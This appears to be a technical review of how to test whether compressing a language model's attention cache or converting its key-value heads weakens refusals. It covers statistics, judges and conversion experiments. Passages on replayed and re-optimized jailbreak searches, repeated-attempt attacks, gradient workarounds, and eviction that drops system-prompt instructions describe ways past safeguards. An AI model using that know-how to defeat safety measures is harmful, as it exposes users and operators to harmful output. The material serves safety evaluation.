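| | Variant refuses | Variant answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference refuses | 488 | 12 | 500 |
| Reference answers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 498 | 22 | 520 |

The refusal rate falls 0.4 percentage points, from 96.2% to 95.8%. The refusal flip rate is 12 out of 500, or 2.4%. Its Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that Xu and colleagues also use, runs from 1.4% to 4.1%.

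McNemar's test uses only the 22 prompts on which the two versions disagree. If both versions were equally likely to refuse, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact, one-sided form of the test, which calculates the probability of getting at least as many losses by chance alone. For 12 or more losses in 22 disagreements, that probability is 0.42, so these results give no reason to think that the variant refuses less often overall.

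The uncertainty in the fall also depends mainly on the disagreements. With $b$ lost refusals, $c$ new ones and $N$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

This comes to 0.90 points in the example. Treating the two refusal rates as independent would give 1.22 points, and a tester could miss a real difference. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because both versions get the same prompts, some of which are easier to refuse than others.

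### Non-inferiority

A statistically nonsignificant result does not show that two versions behave alike. With only five prompts, McNemar's test would find no significant difference for almost any variant. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that such a result is consistent with both equivalence and too little data.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The version in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) assumes that the new model is unacceptably worse than the reference, meaning worse by at least a certain margin, unless the data refute this. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and requires testers to fix it before they have the data.

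The variant passes if even the pessimistic end of the estimate lies within the margin. In the example, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the fall in the refusal rate is

$$0.38 + 1.645 \times 0.90 \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

The variant therefore passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of 1 point. The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the bound, because anyone who already knew the bound could choose a margin to get either verdict. Failing the stricter test means only that 520 prompts were too few to rule out a fall of more than a point in the refusal rate. Without the pairing, the bound would be 2.4 points and the variant would fail both tests.

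Medical researchers use the same procedure for treatments that are cheaper or gentler than the standard one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The trial's researchers set a margin of 8 percentage points. They measured a difference of 0.1 points, with an upper limit of 3.9, so they accepted the gentler treatment as non-inferior.

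Statistics cannot determine what margin is acceptable. A margin of 2 percentage points on harmful requests allows up to 20 more answers for every 1,000 such requests. An operator might accept that for requests to reproduce song lyrics but not for requests about weapons.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. Gringras tested models inside scaffolds, which are programs that manage a model's prompts and tools. He had registered a margin of 2 points in either direction beforehand. One scaffold, which has the model alternate between reasoning and actions, lowered average safety by 0.8 points. With tens of thousands of answers, this drop was statistically significant but within the margin.

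Individual models changed much more than the average over models did. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a scaffold that splits up the task lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8. A single margin on a pooled average would therefore be a poor safeguard, whether the average is over models or over kinds of harm. In Kübler and colleagues' simulations, pooling all the questions was the most sensitive test when a loss affected every task, but looking for the largest drop in any single task worked better when the loss affected only one.

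Even within one model and one category, passing the test on the refusal rate is not enough. In the example, the 10 new refusals offset most of the 12 lost ones in the rate, but they do not undo any harm the 12 answers might cause. The tester should set a separate limit on the refusal flip rate and have someone read the 12 answers. If the rerun of the reference model also loses about 12 refusals, there is little reason to blame the alteration, but if it loses none, there is good reason to blame it.

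### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Suppose the two versions are equally likely to refuse and disagree on 4.2% of prompts, as in the example. For an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs about 650 prompts with a margin of 2 points and about 2,600 with a margin of 1 point.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to change. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on a large knowledge test, with some randomness in its answers, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the test almost in half. The remaining questions accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 scores that changed when they ran a version with 4-bit weights.

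Using only borderline prompts is riskier when measuring refusals, because the prompts that a model always refuses may include the most dangerous ones, where a lost refusal matters most. It also gives a higher flip rate than the full set would, so the two rates are not comparable.

Detecting rare failures takes large samples. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in 500 independent trials is $(1-p)^{500}$. This is about 5% when $p$ is 0.6%, so a test with no failures in 500 prompts cannot rule out a failure rate of about 0.6%. For a service that receives 100,000 similar requests, that could mean 600 harmful answers. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% by the same 5% standard takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000.

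These figures assume that the prompts are independent and resemble what users send. Standard test sets contain many near-duplicates, and ten wordings of one request provide less information than ten different requests. Larsen removed near-duplicates from AdvBench before testing, which left 491 of its 520 prompts.

### The choice of judge

Two judges can give quite different refusal rates for the same answers. Larsen had two language models label 35,005 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. By his counts, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 87.0% of them as refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku 80.4%. Nearly half of the disagreements were over whether an answer was a full or a partial refusal.

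Using the same judge for both versions removes much of this problem, since a judge that is always too strict is too strict with both. This does not help if the judge's error rate differs between the two versions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's answers are less accurate on answers from other models, which may be worded differently. An alteration that changes how a model words its refusals could also make the judge less accurate.

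A judge can also give identical answers different labels. Larsen looked at prompts for which all five greedy answers were identical. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such prompts with Qwen2.5-7B and 1 of 643 with Llama-3.1-8B. The judge was sampling its output at random. Testers can avoid this by running the judge with greedy decoding and by automatically giving identical answers the same label.

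Keyword matching takes the least compute of the methods for identifying refusals, but it is also the least reliable. It counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't help with that", so it misses soft refusals, which give no harmful help but contain none of the usual phrases. Gringras found that scoring refusals by keywords instead of with a language model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

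Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* how this can distort a test of a compressed cache. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after a system message with safety instructions and 2,048 tokens of harmless filler. The filler stood in for the documents or earlier conversation that often come before a request. The model answered each request twice, once with its full cache and once after eviction had removed all but the first four tokens and the most recent 30%.

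| How the answers were judged | Full cache | 30% of cache |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 98.0% refused | 80.5% refused |
| HarmBench classifier | 99.0% refused | 99.5% refused |
| Llama-3.2-3B as judge | 95.0% refused | 95.5% refused |

When scored by the keyword list, the model's refusal rate fell by 17.5 percentage points, and McNemar's test put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at about one in 100 million. The other two judges showed almost no change on the same answers. A person then read 56 answers that the keyword list and the classifier had labeled differently, and agreed with the classifier on 53. Of the 56, 51 were refusals that the keyword list had missed. Eviction had mostly changed how the model worded its refusals and had little effect on how often it refused.

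The gap between the judges depended heavily on the conditions. Without filler, the keyword rate did not change, and with 512 tokens of filler it fell by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The rate also stayed the same with SnapKV, an eviction method that keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt. The keyword rate fell by 20 points even when there were no safety instructions to evict, so deleted instructions do not fully explain why the model lost its usual phrasing. Protecting the first 64 tokens instead of the first four raised the rate from 80.5% to 87.5%, and protecting 128 brought no further gain.

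Other models gave very different results. With 4-bit weights, the keyword-based refusal rate fell by 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 11.5 for Qwen2.5-3B and 57 for Llama-3.2-3B. The HarmBench classifier counted all 200 of the Llama model's answers as refusals, while the keyword list counted 78. The two methods therefore disagreed on at least 122 answers, more than the 56 that a person read. Because the classifier is built to detect harmful content, it would also count garbled text as a refusal. Some of the Llama model's answers may have been nonsense rather than soft refusals.

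The choice of prompts mattered most for the safety results. The main test used a public collection in the style of HarmBench. On 200 prompts from the official HarmBench set, the refusal rate measured by the classifier also fell, from 97.0% to 92.5% (p = 0.035). A net loss of 9 refusals with that p-value fits only one pair of counts, 12 lost refusals and 3 new ones, which gives a refusal flip rate of 6.2%. These counts put the upper bound on the fall at 7.6 percentage points. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the main test that eviction leaves refusals intact and only makes keyword lists miscount them.

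These results suggest using a keyword list only for a first look. It is better to have a classifier or language model label all the answers, and then have people read every answer whose label changed, without knowing which version wrote it. They should also read a random sample of the other answers, because if the classifier or model makes the same mistake on both versions, the label doesn't change.

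### Replayed and re-optimized attacks

Comparing attack success rates fairly requires running any automated attack search separately on each model. The search fits its strings to one model by keeping those that bring that model closer to a harmful answer, so replaying the reference model's strings on the served variant makes the variant look more resistant than it is.

Part of the reason is that the search for an attack string often stops as soon as the model produces a harmful answer, so that answer may be only slightly more likely than a refusal. Dutta and colleagues found that answers with small margins are the most likely to change under compression. Their data came from multiple-choice questions, but the reasoning applies to attacks too. Even a random change to the model, which makes it no safer, will stop some of the successful strings from working.

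An attacker with access to the variant would search for attack strings on the variant itself, so the success rate of a new search is a better guide to how well the variant resists attack than the success rate of strings found on the reference model. Suppose a search finds working strings for 100 harmful requests on the reference model, and 70 of them still work on the variant. Reusing those strings gives an attack success rate of 70%, but a new search on the variant might succeed for all 100 requests.

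Replaying the old attack strings is still useful because successful attacks circulate on the internet, and many people will try them unchanged on whatever model they can reach. The tester should therefore report the success rates of both the replayed strings and the new search. For a fair comparison, the new search must start from the same harmful requests and make the same number of attempts on both versions. The results are then still paired by request, even though the strings differ, so McNemar's test applies as before.

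The search method also has to suit the alteration. Many attacks use gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output. Gradients work normally on a model with converted heads. A quantized cache rounds its numbers, so a tiny change in the input often has no effect, and the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. A search that relies on that gradient could fail for this reason and make the variant look robust. The tester can instead calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding and try the resulting strings on the real variant, or use a search that needs only the model's answers.

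Some attackers can succeed without a search, by repeating the same request. Larsen calculated from compliance rates that, where a model had complied with a harmful request at least once in 20 runs, an attacker would need a median of two attempts to get a harmful answer. The tester should therefore give each version the same number of attempts per request and count the requests that succeed at least once. If a version's chance of complying with a request rises from 1% to 3% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts rises from 18% to 46%.

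## Experiments that convert trained models to shared or compressed key and value heads

Nobody appears to have published a safety test of the same model before and after a conversion to shared heads. A non-exhaustive search on December 4, 2026, of preprints from 2025 onwards found none. Researchers have measured how well converted models keep their other abilities, and some of their experiments separate the effect of changing the heads from the effect of the retraining that follows. Either change could make a model lose its refusals.

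### Averaging heads and uptraining

Ainslie and colleagues first average the key matrices within each group of heads, and do the same for the value matrices. With 32 heads in 8 groups, each new matrix is the average of four old ones. They then continue pre-training on the same data with the same settings, a step called uptraining. Their main experiments used 5% of the original number of steps, which took about 600 chip-days on Google's TPUv3 processors.

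They tested the method on T5, a family of Google models in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. They converted only the decoder's attention, because the encoder processes its tokens in parallel and memory rarely limits its speed. After uptraining, they fine-tuned each model separately for seven tasks: five kinds of summarization, English-to-German translation, and the question-answering test TriviaQA.

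| Model | Seconds per sample | Average score | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Large, multi-head | 0.37 | 46.0 | 78.2 |
| T5 XXL, multi-head | 1.51 | 47.2 | 81.9 |
| T5 XXL, 8 key-value heads | 0.28 | 47.1 | 81.6 |
| T5 XXL, multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 | 81.3 |

The version with 8 key-value heads was 5.4 times as fast as the multi-head original and scored 0.1 points lower on average. The multi-query version was slightly faster still but scored 0.6 points below the original. Both were faster and scored higher than T5 Large, a smaller model with multi-head attention.

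Ainslie and colleagues converted T5 Large to multi-query attention in three ways. Averaging the key and value heads worked best, followed by keeping only the first head, and starting with random key and value matrices worked worst. They think this order reflects how much information each method preserves from the original model. T5 XXL with 8 key-value heads performed reasonably before any uptraining, while the multi-query version needed uptraining to be useful. Both improved with 5% uptraining, and increasing it to 10% brought smaller gains.

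Shazeer trained his multi-query models from scratch. When Ainslie and colleagues did the same with T5 Large, the training loss spiked repeatedly, and the finished models failed as soon as they were fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. Uptrained multi-query models were more stable, but their results still varied so much that Ainslie and colleagues averaged three fine-tuning runs on the unstable tasks. Grouped-query models seemed to be stable. Runs of the same recipe that differ this much in quality might also differ in their refusals, in which case a safety test of one converted model would be weak evidence about another.

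The experiment provides little direct evidence about refusals, because the original T5 models had no safety training and so no trained refusals to lose. Each model was also then fine-tuned for a single task. Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge that Rouge, the word-overlap score they used for summaries, is flawed, and that they did not compare their uptrained T5 XXL with one trained from scratch with shared heads.

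### Choosing which heads to merge

The simplest way to form groups is to merge neighbouring heads, but neighbouring heads may not be similar. In *QCQA*, Joshi, Laddha and colleagues (2024) look for groups that lose less quality at a given cache size. They tested their method on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and retrained the models on a cleaned version of Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. According to *Beyond Uniform Query Distribution* (2024), the method minimizes a weight-sharing error, which measures how far sharing moves the heads from their original matrices.

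*Optimised Grouped-Query Attention Mechanism for Transformers* (Chen et al.) allows groups of different sizes. The method starts with equal groups and moves heads to the group they most resemble. Comparing the heads' outputs worked better than comparing their weights. On LLaMA-2-7B, the method's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was 7.5% higher than that of merging neighbouring heads into the same number of groups.

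Another approach makes the heads more alike before merging them. Suppose one head gives two tokens the keys 1 and −1, and another gives them −1 and 1. Averaging makes both keys 0, so neither head can distinguish the tokens. But the developer can first reverse the signs of the second head's keys and queries. The two changes cancel, which leaves that head's attention scores the same. Its keys are now 1 and −1, like the first head's, so averaging them loses nothing.

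*Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) applies this idea to whole matrices. The multi-head version of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small open model, averaged 71.4 points on eight tests of reading and common sense. After conversion to 8 key-value heads and retraining on 111.6 million tokens, the model averaged 65.0 without alignment and up to 68.5 with it. Grouping similar heads brought no further gain, although it helped in the experiments of Chen et al. Alignment may already make neighbouring heads similar enough that the choice of groups matters less.

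The effect varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. Without alignment, the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, fell by 10 points, while the score on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, rose by 0.2 points. The same conversion can therefore badly damage one ability and leave another intact, and nobody knows how much it would affect refusals.

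### Converting models to latent attention

*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as nearly universal in modern open models. A developer who wants to shrink a model's cache therefore often starts with a model whose heads already share keys and values. Several recent methods convert these models, as well as older multi-head ones, to latent attention.

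Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Economical Inference*, introduced a method called MHA2MLA. Rotary position encoding prevents a server from absorbing the key matrix into the query matrix, so MHA2MLA first stops rotating all but one in eight of the pairs of numbers in each query and key. In each head, it keeps rotating the pairs whose numbers are largest on average, because these can affect the attention scores most. With this rule, a model with 135 million parameters lost 0.48 points after retraining, compared with 6.49 when the slowest-rotating pairs kept their rotation instead.

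The second step compresses the unrotated keys together with the values. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices in order of size. Keeping only the first $r$ terms gives the closest approximation of rank $r$:

$$W \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$$

Ji and colleagues joined the matrices for the unrotated keys and the values side by side and truncated the combined matrix, so that the model stores a single vector for both. They then retrained the whole network. Compressing keys and values separately gave worse results.

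For each head and token, the original Llama-2-7B stores 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. The converted model stores 16 rotated key numbers plus 64, 32 or 16 compressed numbers per head.

| Numbers stored per head and token | Share of original cache | Six short tests | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100% | 60.2 | 27.4 |
| 80 | 31.25% | 59.5 | 27.1 |
| 48 | 18.75% | 59.6 | 26.3 |
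| 32 | 12.5% | 59.0 | 24.4 |

The short tests are multiple-choice questions on knowledge and common sense, and LongBench consists of tasks with long documents. Retraining used 6 billion tokens, 0.3% of the original amount. Larger models lost less. With the cache cut to 18.75% of its original size, the short-test average fell by 2.4 points for the model with 135 million parameters and by 0.6 points for Llama-2-7B.

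Quantizing the original Llama-2-7B's cache to 2 bits also reduces it to one eighth of its size, but the model then scored only 21.2 or 18.5 on LongBench, depending on the quantization method. Conversion therefore preserved quality better at the same cache size, but it may not preserve refusals better.

Ji and colleagues observed that the converted models' training loss rose and fell in step with the original's, which they take as a sign that conversion does little harm to the model's internal knowledge. But training loss, like perplexity, measures only how well a model predicts ordinary text, so it could stay the same even if the model refused fewer harmful requests.

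### Exact rewriting followed by training

*TransMLA* starts with the exact rewrite of grouped-query attention as latent attention, which leaves the cache the same size. The model can then be trained to use the additional freedom of latent attention. The researchers did this with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, training only the key and value layers on instructions and answers that included mathematics and programming. For comparison, they gave the original grouped-query models the same training. The rewritten models reached a lower training loss and scored higher, especially in mathematics and programming.

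The gain seems to depend on how the equivalent model is written. A model rewritten by simply copying the keys, without decomposing their matrices, scored 82.11% on a mathematics test, barely above the grouped-query model's 81.96%. The researchers conclude that the decomposition caused most of the improvement.

Two ways of writing the same function can lead to different models after further training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 1, and that factor is the product of two weights, which could be 1 and 1 or 4 and ¼. A small step of ordinary gradient descent changes the product in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 in the first case and about 16 in the second, so the same step changes the second network's behaviour about eight times as much. The way the developer rewrote the model can therefore affect which behaviours change during training.

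### Distilling the original model into the converted one

The newest of these methods, from *MLAfication* (Wang, Xie and Ji, October 2026), extends MHA2MLA to models such as Qwen3, which rescale each key to a standard length before computing attention scores. The rescaling factor differs from token to token, so a server can't absorb it into the query matrix. The method replaces this factor with its average over a sample of text, computed separately for each key-value head. In the paper's example head, the average stayed between 0.819 and 0.831 for texts of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens.

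A stable average does not show how much individual tokens differ from it. A token whose key is twice the average length would get scores twice as large as in the original model. Retraining has to compensate for such errors using the text it is run on, and an unusual request may contain tokens that were rare in that text.

Wang and colleagues retrain the converted model by distillation. The original and converted models read the same text, and training brings the converted model's probabilities for each next token closer to the original's. Uptraining instead trains the model only to predict the token that actually comes next. Wang and colleagues train only the query, key and value matrices and some related scaling numbers, which make up 0.91 billion of the 8.19 billion parameters in Qwen3-8B.

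Distillation worked better than ordinary next-token training on long texts, with higher scores in all 12 LongBench comparisons. For example, Qwen3-8B with an 81.25% smaller cache and all parameters trained scored 30.3 after distillation and 26.2 after next-token training. On short tests, distillation scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons. Training all the parameters instead of the small selection made almost no difference on average.

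Before retraining, using this method to cut Qwen2.5-7B's cache by 43.75% lowered its average on the short tests only from 63.4 to 60.4, but lowered its LongBench score from 29.1 to 7.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that removing rotations weakens the model's ability to track position, which matters more in long texts. Someone who ran only the short tests would have missed the drop on LongBench, and a loss of refusals could go unnoticed in the same way. Retraining repaired most of the damage. After 1.2 billion tokens of distillation, the model scored 27.3 on LongBench even with a cache 81.25% smaller than the original.

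### What the conversions were tested on

None of these experiments includes a safety test among its main results.

| Conversion | Models | Main tests | Refusal, jailbreak or agent-safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and colleagues | T5 Large, T5 XXL | Summarization, translation, question answering | No |
| Joshi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Accuracy compared with plain grouping | No |
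| Chen et al. | LLaMA-2-7B | MMLU | No |
| *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Eight tests of reading and common sense | No |
| *TransMLA* | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | Mathematics, programming | No |
| Ji and colleagues | Four models, up to Llama-2-7B | Six short tests, LongBench | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Four models, up to Qwen3-30B-A3B | Six short tests, LongBench, speed | No |

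A refusal test would often have added little to these experiments. Wang and colleagues used only base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse requests. Ji and colleagues also started from pre-trained models. Testing whether conversion removes refusals requires converting a model that already refuses, such as the chat version of Llama 2.

Such an experiment might find that refusals survive conversion. Converted models can come close to the original on many tasks, distillation trains them to give the same answers, and most of the weights can stay frozen. If refusing a harmful request depends on the same abilities as understanding an ordinary one, it should survive about as well. But Mistral-7B lost refusals with a 4-bit cache while its perplexity hardly changed. Quantizing the cache is a different kind of change, but this result is still a reason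 not to assume that refusals survive conversion.

### Low-rank compression and invented steps

The closest work to a safety test of a low-rank conversion is a study of weight compression in general. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) truncated the weight matrices of Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by singular value decomposition, then tested whether the models could still report written procedures correctly. MHA2MLA uses the same kind of truncation, but only on keys and values. Kennedy and Kennedy did not test the key and value matrices separately or try to make the cache smaller, and they describe no retraining after the truncation.

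Each test gave the model two made-up operating procedures and asked it to list the exact steps of one of them. Each procedure had ten steps, plus an eleventh that applied only under a certain condition. The researchers counted the steps in the answer that did not belong to the requested procedure. For Mistral and Llama, they used 24 procedures, two wordings of the question and three random seeds, which gave 144 paired comparisons for each compressed version. They ran a smaller test on Qwen.

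For comparison, Kennedy and Kennedy also pruned the models by setting the smallest individual weights to zero. They looked for versions that still added steps but kept perplexity to at most about 1.15 times the original's, a limit many developers use when deciding whether to accept a compressed model.

| Model and compression | Perplexity relative to original | Added wrong steps per question | 95% interval |
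|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, light truncation | 1.069 | +1.73 | 1.08 to 2.42 |
| Mistral-7B, pruning | 1.176 | −0.15 | −0.38 to 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B, truncation | 1.17 | +0.21 | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0 to 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, light truncation | 1.089 | +0.06 | 0.00 to 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, heavier truncation | 1.290 | +1.29 | 0.74 to 1.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruning | 1.289 | +0.07 | 0.02 to 0.13 |

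Only Mistral clearly passes the perplexity check and fails the test. Kennedy and Kennedy also count Qwen as passing, but its ratio of 1.17 is above their own limit. With Llama, truncation raised perplexity beyond the limit before the model started adding many steps, so the check would have caught the problem. The difference between truncation and pruning is more convincing because it appears in every model. For Mistral, it is stronger evidence than if both methods had raised perplexity equally, because pruning raised it more than light truncation did and still added no steps.

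The result falls somewhat short of showing a failure of agent safety, because the models only listed steps, without carrying any out, and had no tools. The count also includes steps copied from the other procedure in the prompt, so some of the errors may come from confusing the two documents rather than inventing steps. Kennedy and Kennedy write that the compressed models also pass MMLU, but they give no MMLU scores for them. Still, an agent that adds steps to a maintenance procedure could do real damage, and perplexity did not reveal the problem in Mistral.

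Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the difference to how the errors are arranged. Truncation removes whole directions from a matrix, so its errors are coordinated, while pruning scatters small errors over many weights. They propose flagging a compressed model if more than 0.7% of its total squared error lies in the eight largest directions of each matrix's error and the squared error exceeds 1% of the squared weights. This rule sorts all six versions of Mistral and Llama correctly. However, it does not cover refusals, and they set its thresholds using those same six versions, so it has not been shown to work on new ones.

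### Why calibration text matters

A low-rank conversion could remove refusals without affecting ordinary text much if the two depend on different directions in the matrices. *LSSF*, by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, gives some reason to think they do. It describes a method for repairing safety based on the observation that the safety information in a model's weights has a low-rank structure. If a model's refusals depend on a few directions, truncation could remove one of them, depending on how it ranks them.

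Plain singular value decomposition ranks directions by the size of the weights alone. Wang and colleagues instead choose the approximation with the smallest error on a sample of calibration text, so the ranking also depends on how often the text uses each direction. Suppose a matrix multiplies inputs along direction A by 1 and inputs along direction B by 3. Ordinary text uses A at every token and B at one token in 10,000, with inputs of equal size. If only one direction can be kept, plain decomposition keeps B because it has the larger factor. The calibrated method multiplies each factor by the square root of the fraction of tokens that use the direction. This gives 1 for A and $3 \times \sqrt{0.0001} = 0.03$ for B, so it keeps A.

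Keeping A is better for ordinary quality. On Qwen2.5-7B with 68.75% less cache, the calibrated method reduced the average squared error in the attention outputs from 482 to 87 before retraining. But if the model used B mainly to recognize harmful requests, the calibrated method would discard B because such requests are rare in the calibration text. A developer could guard against this by including harmful requests, and refusals of them, in that text. The example shows only how a conversion could lose directions like B. Whether the key and value matrices of real models contain such directions is an open question.

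### How further training can weaken refusals

Even if merging or compressing the heads left refusals intact, the retraining could weaken them. If the training text has no examples of refusing harmful requests, nothing directly rewards the model for continuing to refuse, and changes that improve its performance on other text may weaken refusals.

Zhou and colleagues note that training on data without harmful content can undermine a model's safety. In *S³LoRA*, Ao, Ehsan and Ramchurn describe the same risk for agents trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices that are added to them. Their warning is relevant to Wang and colleagues' method, which freezes about 89% of the weights in Qwen3-8B. The model's refusals can still change, because the trained parts can alter the inputs to the frozen parts.

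Conversions now use much less retraining. Ainslie and colleagues used 5% of the original training steps, and Ji and colleagues used 0.3% to 0.6% of the original tokens. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on at most 1.2 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the 18 trillion it was originally trained on. A shorter run gives a model's behaviour less opportunity to change, but the learning rate and the choice of text also matter. A short run on unsuitable text could do more harm than a long one on a mixture that includes refusals.

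### Whether distillation or new safety training restores them

Distillation from the reference model looks like the most natural remedy. A developer who downloads a finished chat model usually doesn't have its safety training data, but can run the model and train the converted version to match its answers. The evidence that this works for converted models covers only quality. Wang and colleagues distilled base models on ordinary text, so their experiments could not show whether distillation restores refusals.

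The choice of text would probably decide the outcome. Suppose the original model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 98% of the time and "Sure" 2% of the time, while for the converted model the shares are 85% and 15%. At that token, the distillation loss, which is the KL divergence, is

$$0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.85} + 0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.15} \approx 0.10$$

If only one token in 10,000 of the training text begins an answer to a harmful request, the difference adds 0.00001 to the average loss. Training would then put little pressure on the model to correct it, even though the share of answers that begin with "Sure" has risen more than sevenfold. If the frequency were one token in 100, the difference would add 0.001.

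A developer could add harmful requests to the distillation text and use the original model's answers as the target. The safety test must then exclude those requests and their near-duplicates, because a model may learn to refuse familiar requests and still answer new ones. The distillation text should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that the converted model does not learn to refuse too much.

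The alternative is new safety training, which doesn't have to imitate the original model and so could make the converted model refuse more reliably than before. But the retrained model might also refuse different requests and be open to different attacks, so the old safety results would not apply to it. Zhou and colleagues object that repairs by fine-tuning add complexity and computation, and they propose correcting the weights with a low-rank projection instead. Ao and colleagues also propose a correction applied after training, for agents trained with LoRA. Both methods were designed for ordinary fine-tuning, so they would have to be shown to work on a model with converted heads, and the repaired model would still need to be tested.

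### Converting before or after safety training

A developer can avoid much of this problem by changing the heads early, either by training a model with shared heads from scratch or by converting a base model before giving it safety training, so that it learns to refuse with the heads it will have in use. In either case, safety tests of the finished model cover its attention design. Results from a related multi-head model would still not apply to it, even if both came from the same base model, because each had its own safety training.

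The difficult case is converting a model after safety training, when the developer already has test results and wants to keep relying on them. The refusals measured in those tests must then persist through both the change to the heads and the retraining. An outside operator who adapts a downloaded chat model is usually in this position.

To find out whether the conversion or the retraining causes a loss, researchers need a control model that gets the same retraining without the conversion. Wang and colleagues used one when measuring quality. In one comparison, the original Qwen2.5-7B averaged 63.4 on the short tests, and further training without conversion raised its average to 64.1. The converted version, trained on the same data, averaged 63.6, so the conversion lowered the average by half a point. Without the control, conversion would have seemed to help slightly, because the training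 data raised the average by more than the conversion lowered it.

With refusals, the training might push the result the other way. Suppose a chat model refuses 96% of harmful requests, a control copy given further training refuses 90%, and a converted copy given the same training refuses 88%. Most of the loss would then come from the training, and better training text might prevent it. If the control still refused 96%, the loss would come from the conversion, and the developer might do better to keep more key-value heads or store a longer compressed vector. An operator who only wants to know whether the old safety results still hold can skip the control and compare the converted model directly with the original, since users are exposed to the combined effect of training and conversion.

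## Safety tests on models that discard or merge cached tokens

A quantized cache keeps an inexact copy of every earlier token, whereas cache eviction deletes some tokens completely. The deleted tokens may include a rule that appears only in the prompt. For example, developers train models to refuse help with weapons, but an instruction to keep a bank's pricing rules private appears only in the system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation).

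### How eviction rules choose tokens

An eviction rule ranks the cached tokens and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. The ranking can depend on a token's position, on how much attention it receives, or on the size of its key. Alex Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) compared five methods in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*.

| Method | Tokens it keeps |
|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few tokens and the most recent ones |
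| H2O | Those that receive the most attention from all later tokens |
| TOVA | Those that receive the most attention from the last token |
| SnapKV | The last few tokens, and the earlier ones that receive the most attention from them |
| K-Norm | Those with the shortest keys |

K-Norm ranks tokens by the length of their key vectors, without using attention scores, because tokens with shorter keys tend to receive more attention. None of these methods requires training, unlike learned sparse attention.

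Merging is meant to keep some of the content of the tokens it removes. *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested one merging method, CAM, which adds the value of each token it is about to remove to the values of tokens that stay. CAM discards the removed token's key, so a later query that would have matched that key can no longer retrieve the token. A query that matches one of the remaining keys also retrieves some of the removed token's content, whether or not it is relevant.

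Some eviction methods are hard to use on real servers. *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, does not output the attention scores that many eviction rules need, and that repeated eviction frees no memory in a paged cache. A server can reuse a block of the cache only when every token in it is gone. If a block holds 16 tokens and a rule deletes 70% of all tokens at random positions, the chance that a given block is empty is $0.7^{16}$, or 0.3%. StreamingLLM avoids both problems because it needs no scores and deletes tokens in one unbroken run, but it is also one of the methods that leaked the most in Alex Chen's experiments.

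### How a prompt can lose an instruction

Suppose a prompt has a 60-token system instruction, a 2,000-token document and a 40-token request, and the server keeps 30% of the tokens, which is 630. StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 and the last 626. These include the whole request and 586 tokens of the document, but only 4 of the 60 instruction tokens.

Whether SnapKV keeps the instruction depends on the request. If SnapKV uses the last 64 tokens to choose which cached tokens to keep, those 64 include the request and the end of the document. When the request is for a summary, they will probably attend mostly to the document, so SnapKV may discard the instruction. It might keep the instruction if the request relates to it. K-Norm does not use the request to choose which tokens to keep.

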